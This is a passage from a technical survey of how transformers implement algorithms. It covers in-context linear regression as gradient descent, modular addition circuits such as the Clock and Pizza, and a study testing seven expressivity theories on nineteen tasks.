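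These networks also received each x and its y in one token, whereas a normal prompt puts them in separate tokens. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring token just before performance jumped, which suggests that the layer was copying each y next to its x. This is similar to the first half of the induction heads described earlier. The researchers could train this model only with softmax in the first layer.

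Softmax makes the gradient step itself harder to implement. A single softmax head did worse than one step of gradient descent. For small scores, softmax is roughly a constant plus the score, so subtracting one head's output from another's can cancel the constant. With such changes, ordinary transformers also came close to the construction, but they matched it less closely than transformers with linear attention did.

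### Global minima, critical points and paths

Those results come from particular training runs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved what the best possible single layer does. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance λₖ in direction k, and that w follows a standard normal distribution. The linear attention layer with the lowest expected loss then performs one preconditioned gradient step, meaning one with a different step size in each direction:

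step size in direction k = 1 / (λₖ + (λₖ + Σⱼ λⱼ)/N)

Steps are shorter in directions where the inputs vary more, and all steps are shorter when there are fewer examples. If every variance is 1 and there are d inputs, every step size is N/(N + d + 1), and the layer matches von Oswald and colleagues' construction up to rescaling.

With one input and two examples, this step size is 1/2, so the best layer would answer 7.5 to the query of 3 in the example above, not 6. It overshoots because it has to use one step size for every prompt, and the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than average for this distribution.

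*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that every global minimum of its one-layer model performs a gradient step, which von Oswald and colleagues had not shown. A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss, and training may never reach one. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that a single layer does reach one from a suitable starting point when trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

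For deeper networks, most of the proofs concern critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. A critical point can be a minimum or a point that training passes by or leaves.

| Proof | Linear attention layers | What it concerns | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | One | Global minimum | One preconditioned step |
| *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* | One | All global minima | One gradient step |
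| *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* | One | Path of training | One preconditioned step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Two, with most weights fixed | Global minimum under that restriction | Two steps, with a step size for each input |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any number, inputs left unchanged | Critical points | One preconditioned step per layer |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any number, inputs may change | Critical points | A version of GD++ |

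The last row gives GD++ exactly when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In experiments with three layers, Ahn and colleagues found that training produced weights with the predicted structure and a loss close to zero. These critical points may therefore be global minima, though Ahn and colleagues did not prove it.

### When training ends somewhere else

Language models train on sequences rather than labelled pairs, so Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analysed a linear attention layer that predicts the next vector in a sequence. Each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, which rotates each complex coordinate by its own fixed angle. They proved that gradient flow trains the layer to perform one step of gradient descent if the weights start in a suitable diagonal form and the first vector meets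 certain conditions. The first vector meets them if its coordinates are drawn independently from the same zero-mean distribution.

If the first vector is always (1, 1, …, 1), training does not end at a plain gradient step unless the off-diagonal weights are held fixed. In simulations where those weights could change, the trained layer appeared to perform some kind of preconditioned gradient step. This result limits the original claim, but the layer still appeared to use a form of gradient descent.

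Even when training finds the gradient step, that step may predict badly. Rotation doesn't change a coordinate's size, so on long sequences the layer's prediction for a coordinate that starts at size a is the correct value multiplied by ηa². If the starting values are normal with variance σ², training gives η = 1/(5σ²). The average of a² is σ², so predictions are on average one fifth of the correct value. η is this small because the squared error depends mostly on the rare large coordinates, which need a short step.

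Softmax changes the algorithm too. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied classification, where y is +1 or −1 and the model has to find weights θ whose product with x has the same sign as y. Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ and take the loss

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ)

If the attention score of example i is −θ·zᵢ, softmax gives it the weight exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ). The weighted average of the zᵢ is exactly −∇L/L, where L is the loss. One softmax layer therefore performs a step of normalised gradient descent, whose length does not shrink with the loss.

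Zhang and Cao then trained such a layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, and proved that it converges to normalised gradient descent instead. They think transformers may learn algorithms that differ from the ones they are trained to imitate.

A less surprising explanation is that the normalisation comes from the architecture. The weights start at zero, and Zhang and Cao prove that on their data training can change only two numbers, the overall step size and a scaling of the inputs. The layer performs normalised gradient descent for any positive values of these numbers, because softmax always divides, so training only had to choose the values. Training multiplies the teacher's step size by about exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the inputs. This is also the typical value of the loss at the starting points used in training, so the longer step roughly undoes the division,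 and the layer imitates its teacher about as well as its architecture allows.

A closed-form formula can replace the repeated steps of gradient descent. For one input variable, the least-squares estimate of w is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², which is 10/5 = 2 for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and gives the right answer for any prompt without noise. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that computes this kind of estimate, using layer normalisation for the division. The trained model's output did not fully match the construction, so the model also used some other mechanism. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports a trained transformer that does use the closed-form method.

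Both papers say the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is unclear. That is too sceptical about single linear layers, where von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights directly, but fair for other architectures. But the reported example also favoured the closed form, because the training targets were the least-squares estimates and the network may have had too few layers for enough gradient steps.

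### Several steps with a scratchpad

One gradient step leaves a large error when examples are scarce. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, calculated this error for a one-layer linear transformer that has to output w itself. For standard normal inputs with d dimensions and N examples, even the best such model has (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) times the squared error of always answering zero. With d = 10 and N = 20, this is 35%.

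With a scratchpad, the same layer can write down its estimate after each step and continue from there. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, it would write 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and so on towards 2. The number of steps needed for a very small error grows only in proportion to log d if there are somewhat more examples than inputs.

Huang, Wang and Lee also proved that gradient flow finds weights close to this construction, but from a very favourable starting point. The blocks of weights that the construction doesn't use start at zero. The two matrices it does use start symmetric and with the same eigenvectors. One other weight stays fixed at its constructed value, −1, throughout training.

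The training data also helps, because an ordinary program computes the correct estimate after each gradient step for every prompt, and the transformer learns to predict the next estimate from the correct previous ones. The proof shows that the model can learn a procedure from worked examples, much as in ALTA's trace supervision for parity. It does not show that the model would learn gradient descent if trained only on prompts and answers. The learned procedure also works on inputs with a different spread, as long as the fixed step size still suits them, and it can run for more steps than in training.

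### Do pretrained language models do this?

All the networks above trained on regression or classification problems, or on sequences generated by a simple rule. In 2023 Dai, Sun and colleagues went much further, claiming that ordinary language models learn from a prompt by implicitly fine-tuning themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues had used "gradient descent" to mean steps on a small model such as y = w·x, whereas fine-tuning applies it to the weights of the language model itself.

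Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence for the bolder claim. Dai, Sun and colleagues had measured how examples in the prompt changed a model's attention outputs, and how similar this change was to the effect of fine-tuning on the same examples. Deutch and colleagues pointed out that the way the original study normalised the vectors could give even unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. With the normalisation removed, they obtained these scores on five datasets:

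| Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An untrained model can't learn from examples in its prompt, so its scores can't reflect a learned form of gradient descent. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the pretrained model scored clearly higher than the untrained one on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of fine-tuning without this backward flow usually matched in-context learning better, but most of the scores were still low.

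Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that weights implementing gradient descent exist from the claim that pretraining produces them. They argue that, for real language models, the regression experiments support only the first claim. Their own evidence comes mainly from LLaMA-7B.

One of their arguments is that more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero in a LLaMA-sized version of von Oswald and colleagues' construction, while LLaMA's actual matrices are nowhere near that sparse. This difference is weak evidence, because a network can carry out the same steps in rotated directions, which makes its matrices dense.

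Their argument from the order of the examples is stronger. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. But when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in the prompt, LLaMA's predictions changed, and changed more than when they fine-tuned the model on the examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent. An approximate match is still possible, because each token in such a model can use only the tokens before it.

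Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the examples and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those it gave when the examples were in the prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. They tried updating the whole model and only the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not test every possible part of the network. They could therefore have missed a small regression model inside LLaMA, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

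More recent work starts from several candidate algorithms instead of one. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and each symbol depends only on the current state. The language models' predictions came close to the best possible ones as the sequences got longer, but no single algorithm matched those predictions across all 75 settings.

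Three classes of algorithm remained plausible. Two predict the next symbol from the last few symbols, and the third works with statistics of pairs and triples. The researchers gave a transformer construction for each class. They then looked for the corresponding quantities along the main directions of the language models' activations, and altered those quantities to see whether the predictions changed. Some of them affected the predictions, and which ones varied with the kind of sequence.

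This does not settle whether the models use gradient descent. A predictor based on the last few symbols can be fitted by gradient descent or by solving the regression directly, and Dai, Gao and colleagues put both methods in the same class. They also found quantities that a probe could read from early layers but that later layers did not use, so someone relying on probes alone could have attributed the wrong algorithm to the models.

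## Modular addition: an algorithm read out of a trained model

Researchers built the gradient-descent layer for linear regression before they found it in trained weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead started by training a small transformer on modular addition, then worked out from its weights how it adds. The model uses sines and cosines, which few people would choose for a hand-built adder.

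Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face, for example, 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. The transformer takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs one of the p possible answers. Unlike the ten-digit adders, it receives each number as a single token instead of separate digits, so the input doesn't indicate that 8 comes after 7.

Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer model on 30% of them. The model had memorised those pairs after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around pass 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%, another case of grokking.

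### Adding by rotation

The model represents the number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. It stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and adds the two angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, so the remainder needs no separate step. Each possible answer c then gets the score

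cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The last step is only a weighted sum, with cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed output weights.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for 2. The scores at all three frequencies are:

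| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, and the five-parameter adder described earlier also picks its digits with a single cosine. But with 113 possible answers, one frequency leaves almost no gap between the scores of the correct answer and the closest wrong one. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. That wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both frequencies, and adding frequency 52 rules it out.

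### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first took Fourier transforms of the weights, which split a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appeared noticeably in the token vectors, and the later parts of the model used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix from the hidden units to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the hidden units' activations closely matched the cosines and sines of w(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

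They then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted formulas in one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Replace the output with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |

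Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the model did worse than guessing. The small improvements elsewhere matter less because the loss was already tiny, but they suggest that the parts outside the formula contribute only noise.

Four more models trained from other random seeds each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it.

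These tests strongly support the formula for the output, but they provide less evidence about where the network multiplies the cosines and sines. A weight matrix alone cannot multiply them, but an attention head can, because it scales a value by an attention weight and both can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do this, each at one frequency. The feed-forward layer can also approximate products.

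### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the Clock. They trained similar transformers with p = 59, but in some of them they fixed the attention so that a and b always got equal weight. Attention of this kind cannot multiply, and the models learned a different method, the Pizza, which averages the points for a and b. The average lies inside the circle, at

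cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum modulo p therefore lie on one line through the centre. To find out which line, the feed-forward layer uses absolute values, which are easy to build because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it doubles the half-angle. The score for c becomes approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

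The Pizza's weakness is that its first factor varies between pairs with the same sum. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the pairs 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all give 2, but their factors are 1, 0.90 and 0.22. When a and b lie almost opposite each other, their average is near the centre, where all the lines meet, and other frequencies have to make up for the small factor.

Zhong and colleagues checked the Pizza formula by reducing a constant-attention model's token vectors to one circle at a time. It explained 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With a single circle, the model got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular values of a − b, as predicted.

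Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to fully learned. To classify the models, they measured whether the output responded equally to small changes in the vectors for a and b, as it does in the Pizza, and how much the right answer's score depended on a − b. Models learned the Pizza when their attention was mostly constant and the Clock when it was mostly learned. Wider models switched to the Clock only when more of the attention was learned. They think this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than the attention. Some models may combine the two algorithms.

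The Clock and the Pizza explain only a minority of the trained models. Only 34% of one-layer models with perfect validation accuracy passed a strict test for circular token vectors, as did 6% to 12% of models with two to four layers. In the others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those models add.

### Gromov's formula for the weights

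Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for the task directly. His network is not a transformer. It has no attention, just one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with frequency k has these weights:

for a: cos(2πka/p + φ)

for b: cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

for answer c: cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ are random, and the output phase must equal their sum. Squaring the sum of the first two cosines produces their product, which contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying that wave by the output weight gives half of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the score from before, plus leftover waves with random phases. Over many neurons, the score terms add up and the leftover waves mostly cancel.

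The formula therefore needs a wide network. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured its accuracy modulo 97, with squaring and with ReLU:

| Hidden neurons | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 4% |
| 64 | 96% | 37% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 256 | 100% | 98% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

Gromov found that trained networks come close to these weights. Their weights are periodic, and their output phases are nearly the sum of the input phases, especially with the AdamW optimiser. Trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths, because training adjusts the phases so that the leftovers cancel better than they do with random phases. Some noise remains in the weights at the end of training. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers and reports similar weights in a network trained to add four.

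Swaroop's trained ReLU networks followed Gromov's rule for phases, but their input weights jumped between two levels, close to a square wave rather than a cosine. Square waves on the input side also did slightly better than cosines in weights built from scratch for ReLU, so training may have found a better shape for that activation function. Still, when Swaroop replaced all the trained weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy stayed above 99.9% with either shape on the input side.

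In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without further training. Squares and absolute values, which are the same for x and −x, kept accuracy at 100%, while cubes, which change sign, reduced it to 4%, about the level of guessing. This fits the explanation, because the cancellation leaves only the part of ReLU that treats x and −x alike.

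### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and few wrong answers are close to the right one on every circle.

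Choosing a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is provably enough, with high probability, to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. In trained Clock models, Pizza models and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to log p. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

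This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' distinction. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two implementations of one search procedure with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the Clock occurs in practice. They looked at the inputs to the hidden units, just after attention, including those in a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs for each frequency filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle do, and looked almost the same as in a Pizza model. They would have traced a circle if attention had already added the angles.

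There is good evidence that attention does not do most of the multiplying, but models with constant attention and models with learned attention are not identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier measurements on many more models, the response to changes in a and b still differed strongly between the two kinds, although the ranges overlapped. They also found a few hidden units that received products from learned attention, which they describe as a weak non-linearity. That agrees with the two multiplying heads in Nanda and colleagues' model. The most plausible reading is that learned attention does some of the multiplication and the feed-forward layer does the rest, in proportions that vary with the architecture. The terminology is still unsettled. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying the algorithms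 but also cites the Pizza algorithm as proof that several exist.

### What a person might have built first

Someone who builds a modular adder by hand has easier options than waves. One is a lookup table with a hidden unit for every pair, which takes 12,769 units for p = 113, compared with 512 in the trained model. Another is the schoolbook rule: add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. If attention supplies s = a + b, three hidden units are enough to compute

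r = s − 113 × (ReLU(s − 112) − ReLU(s − 113))

The output can then select r with the parabola used earlier for lookups, score(c) = 2cr − c².

Training does find something like the lookup table, but one that contains only the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues observed that the wave-based circuit grew while the memorised answers were still in place. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Their models did not generalise without a penalty of this kind. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov's networks generalised under plain gradient descent.

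The schoolbook rule is compact, but it separates the answers poorly for the size of its weights. The parabola needs numbers as large as 112², or 12,544, and the right answer scores only 1 higher than its neighbours. With cosines at all 56 frequencies, no output weight exceeds 1 and the right answer scores 56.5 higher than any other. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks like Gromov's. If the hidden layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible gap between right and wrong answers for a given size of weights comes from cosines that follow Gromov's phase rule and use every frequency. Trained transformers use only a few frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why learned token vectors lead to this.

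*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the waves to statistics of the training data, which shape the leading terms of the gradient. He et al. explain how each neuron settles on one frequency. In a network that starts with small random weights, every neuron contains a little of each frequency. The one that starts out strongest and best aligned between input and output grows fastest and takes over the neuron. This explains why the frequencies differ from one random seed to another. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.

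None of the models these researchers decoded uses the schoolbook rule, though some of the models that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained might. If Nanda and colleagues had considered only a lookup table and the schoolbook rule, they could have rejected both without learning how their model adds.

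## Seven theories tested on nineteen tasks

In every case so far, someone had a construction for the task or managed to decode a trained model. A different choice of cases might have given a different picture of how well theory predicts training. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published a broader test, in which they used each of seven theories to classify 19 tasks as "easy" or "hard" for transformers and compared these predictions with three experiments.

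### What makes a task easy or hard

Six of the theories are about whether one transformer of fixed size could solve a task at every input length, and the last is about learning.

- Star-free: masked transformers with hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages, which can depend on the order of symbols but not on counting in cycles, as parity does. A task is easy if it is such a language.
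- AC⁰: this circuit class, described earlier, contains everything that hard attention can compute without a mask. A task is easy if it belongs to the class.
- TC⁰: this class adds gates that check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which is enough to simulate softmax attention. Again, a task is easy if it belongs to the class.
- C-RASP: a task is easy if a program of fixed size solves it by counting over prefixes.
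- MPC (massively parallel computation): positions act as machines with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough, however much each machine computes in between.
- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle): cut the input in two at any point. A task is easy if the later part, a fixed-size summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of tokens from it always determine the answer.
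- Sensitivity: a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. Otherwise it counts as easy, though the theory only fails to rule it out. It applies to just nine of the tasks.

An "easy" label therefore means different things in different theories. Under C-RASP, it means the task has a program that compiles into a transformer. Under AC⁰ or TC⁰, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out. BAPO has no proven connection to transformers.

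### The experiments and the scores

The first experiment tested learning within the training distribution. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 256 on inputs of one size, between 8 and 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They used between 256 and 65,536 examples and five random seeds, and always trained for 2,048 steps. They corrected accuracy for guessing with the formula (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% at size 256.

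The second experiment extended the length-generalisation test described earlier for majority to the other tasks. It used 27 architectures (three model sizes with nine positional encodings), training sizes of 8 to 32 and test sizes up to 256. Passing the test required one trained model to stay above 90% at every test size.

The third experiment used five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. The researchers switched reasoning off because the theories describe a single pass through the network. A task counted as easy if one of the models solved it at size 128.

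| Theory | Same lengths (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP agreed with the experiments most often, although it led Star-free by only one task in the first column. TC⁰ and MPC did worse than a baseline that labels every task hard, and for pretrained models that baseline did better than all seven theories.

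Altabaa and colleagues found that "hard" predictions hold much more often than "easy" ones. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57%). They explain that "easy" predictions tend to rest on handmade constructions, which training may not find, or on loose upper bounds. The mix of tasks accounts for part of the gap. Since 11 of the 19 tasks turned out hard, "hard" labels given at random would be right 58% of the time and "easy" ones 42%. The actual predictions beat these rates by 27 and 15 percentage points. Twelve of the 40 "hard" predictions also concern just two tasks, both about whether a path connects two points in a graph.

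### Where the predictions failed

| Task | Theories that call it hard | Same lengths | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| One-step lookup | C-RASP | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Two-step lookup | C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Edge existence | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Easy |
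| One bracket type, any depth | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | Hard | Easy | Hard |

Small transformers learned the majority task and generalized to longer inputs. This is a counterexample to the three theories based on hard attention, because hard attention cannot average over the whole input.

Lookup shows the opposite weakness in C-RASP. The one-step version starts at the last symbol and runs the induction-head search from the copying program described earlier. In b c a b d a, the earlier a is followed by b, so the answer is b. The two-step version repeats the search from that b and returns c. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP has no program even for the one-step version, but small transformers learned it, and five of the 27 architectures generalised to longer inputs.

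A prefix count does not depend on the query, so a C-RASP program has to cover every possible query in advance. For a table of 2ᵐ keys and values, the researchers proved that the program's size must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵐ/m. A single softmax head needs vectors of only m + 2 entries, or 22 for a table of about a million keys.

C-RASP correctly predicted that two-step lookup is hard, but apparently for the wrong reason. The trained models solved it only for inputs of eight symbols and never solved the three-step version. However, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had already constructed three-layer transformers that solve both, and the trained models had four layers, so the obstacle seems to be learning. Similarly, the models learned to look up a symbol by its position, and at least one run learned the parity of two hidden bits at fixed positions. But they did not learn the parity of two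 bits whose positions were given in the input, which combines the two skills.

AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC and Sensitivity all predict that binary addition is easy, but models learned it only for short numbers. More data helped and results varied widely between seeds, both of which suggest a problem with learning. The format probably contributed too, because the graded version wrote one number after the other and required the most significant bit of the answer first, without the task-specific encodings that helped in earlier experiments. The theories' predictions were also for a slightly different task, checking a proposed sum. Nearly all random proposals are wrong and stay wrong after one bit changes, so checking has a tiny average sensitivity, but this is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce the sum.

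### Edge existence and denser supervision

In the edge-existence task, the model reads a list of directed connections between points, such as v3 → v8, and must decide whether a particular connection was in the list. Small transformers failed to learn this when they were trained with labels for only the final answer.

Altabaa and colleagues then labelled every connection in the list according to whether it matched the query. The models now learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. For up to 32 points, 4,096 examples were enough. One architecture generalised from 32 points to 256.

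This shows that small transformers can learn the lookup, but it doesn't show that the extra labels alone made the difference, because the researchers also moved the query to the front so that the model could compare each connection with it straight away. They don't report a run with the query first and only the final answer labelled, which would separate the two effects. Still, the parity experiments described earlier also succeeded when training supplied intermediate steps, so the labels probably helped.

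### Budgets, thresholds and lucky seeds

The grades depend on several choices in the study's design, including the fixed training budget. Accuracy on addition was still improving with more data, so a "hard" grade may mean only that 2,048 steps and 65,536 examples were too few.

The 90% threshold is also much stricter for some tasks than for others. A majority model can get every exact tie wrong, which is nearly 5% of 256-bit strings, and still pass. For brackets, the model must list every symbol allowed next at each of 513 positions, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, passing requires at most about one error per 5,000 positions.

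Grading by the best seed has the opposite effect, because one lucky run can make a task count as easy. At sizes of 64 and above, at most one of 25 runs learned the parity of a few hidden bits, but all seven theories are graded correct for predicting that this task is easy.

The results for one type of bracket with unlimited depth depend on both the seed and the architecture. In the first experiment, the models failed above 64 pairs of brackets even when they trained on longer strings. In the second, five seeds of one architecture trained on at most 32 pairs, and one of the five handled 256. That model was narrower than those in the first experiment and had no positional encoding, while they all used rotary positions. The first experiment therefore measures only what its own architecture learns, rather than what transformers in general can learn.

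C-RASP may have lost points this way too. Two of its three errors on longer inputs involve brackets with limited depth, where the trained models failed at eight times the training length. But Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled models with one bracket type that handled a similar task at three times the training length.

### Two parity experiments with opposite results

On parity, the models in the seven-theory study could not fit their training data. With eight-bit strings and the largest training set, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although each of the 256 possible strings came up about 2,000 times during training. By contrast, all eight models trained end to end in *ALTA* were perfect on strings of up to 20 bits.

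| | Seven-theory study | ALTA |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 4 layers, width 256 | 8 or 40 layers, width 512 |
| Attention | Earlier positions only | Whole input |
| Positions | Rotary | Relative or absolute |
| Training strings | One fixed length, random bits | Lengths 0 to 20, balanced by number of 1s |
| Training steps | 2,048 | 50,000 |
| Optimiser and learning rate | AdamW, 0.001 | Adafactor, 0.0005 |

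Neither group tested which of these differences matters. Training time is one plausible explanation, since ALTA's models trained for 24 times as many steps. A run of 2,048 steps may end before a late jump in accuracy like the grokking seen in modular and ten-digit addition.

The choice of strings may also matter. When all strings have eight random bits, knowing seven of them gives no information about the parity, so a model that uses only some of the bits does no better than guessing. ALTA's data included very short strings and many strings with few 1s. If the balance was exact, about 19% of its strings had at most three 1s, compared with about 0.1% of random 20-bit strings. A model could learn these cases first and then extend its answers to higher counts. This would be consistent with the later failures of ALTA's models on strings with more 1s than any in training.

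Altabaa and colleagues think Sensitivity comes closest to explaining their parity failure, because it concerns learning and not just which weights exist. It may well explain why parity is difficult. But parity's average sensitivity doesn't depend on the training time or the mix of strings, so it can't explain why one group failed at eight bits and the other succeeded at 20.

### Bounds on the data needed

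Sensitivity gives only a yes-or-no answer about learning. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples are enough to learn a constructed program. They start with a small transformer that implements a C-RASP program and ask when a larger one, with L layers and width d, would learn the same function.

Their learner uses "guess and check" in place of gradient descent. It picks each weight at random from Q allowed values and starts again until the network fits all the training examples. The larger network is certain to behave like the constructed one if M of its weights take suitable values, whatever the others are. A random guess therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/Qᴹ. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new examples is below ε if the number of examples N satisfies

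N ≥ (M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

For a given program, M is proportional to L × d, while the total number of weights is proportional to L × d². So doubling the width of the larger network roughly doubles the data requirement instead of quadrupling it.

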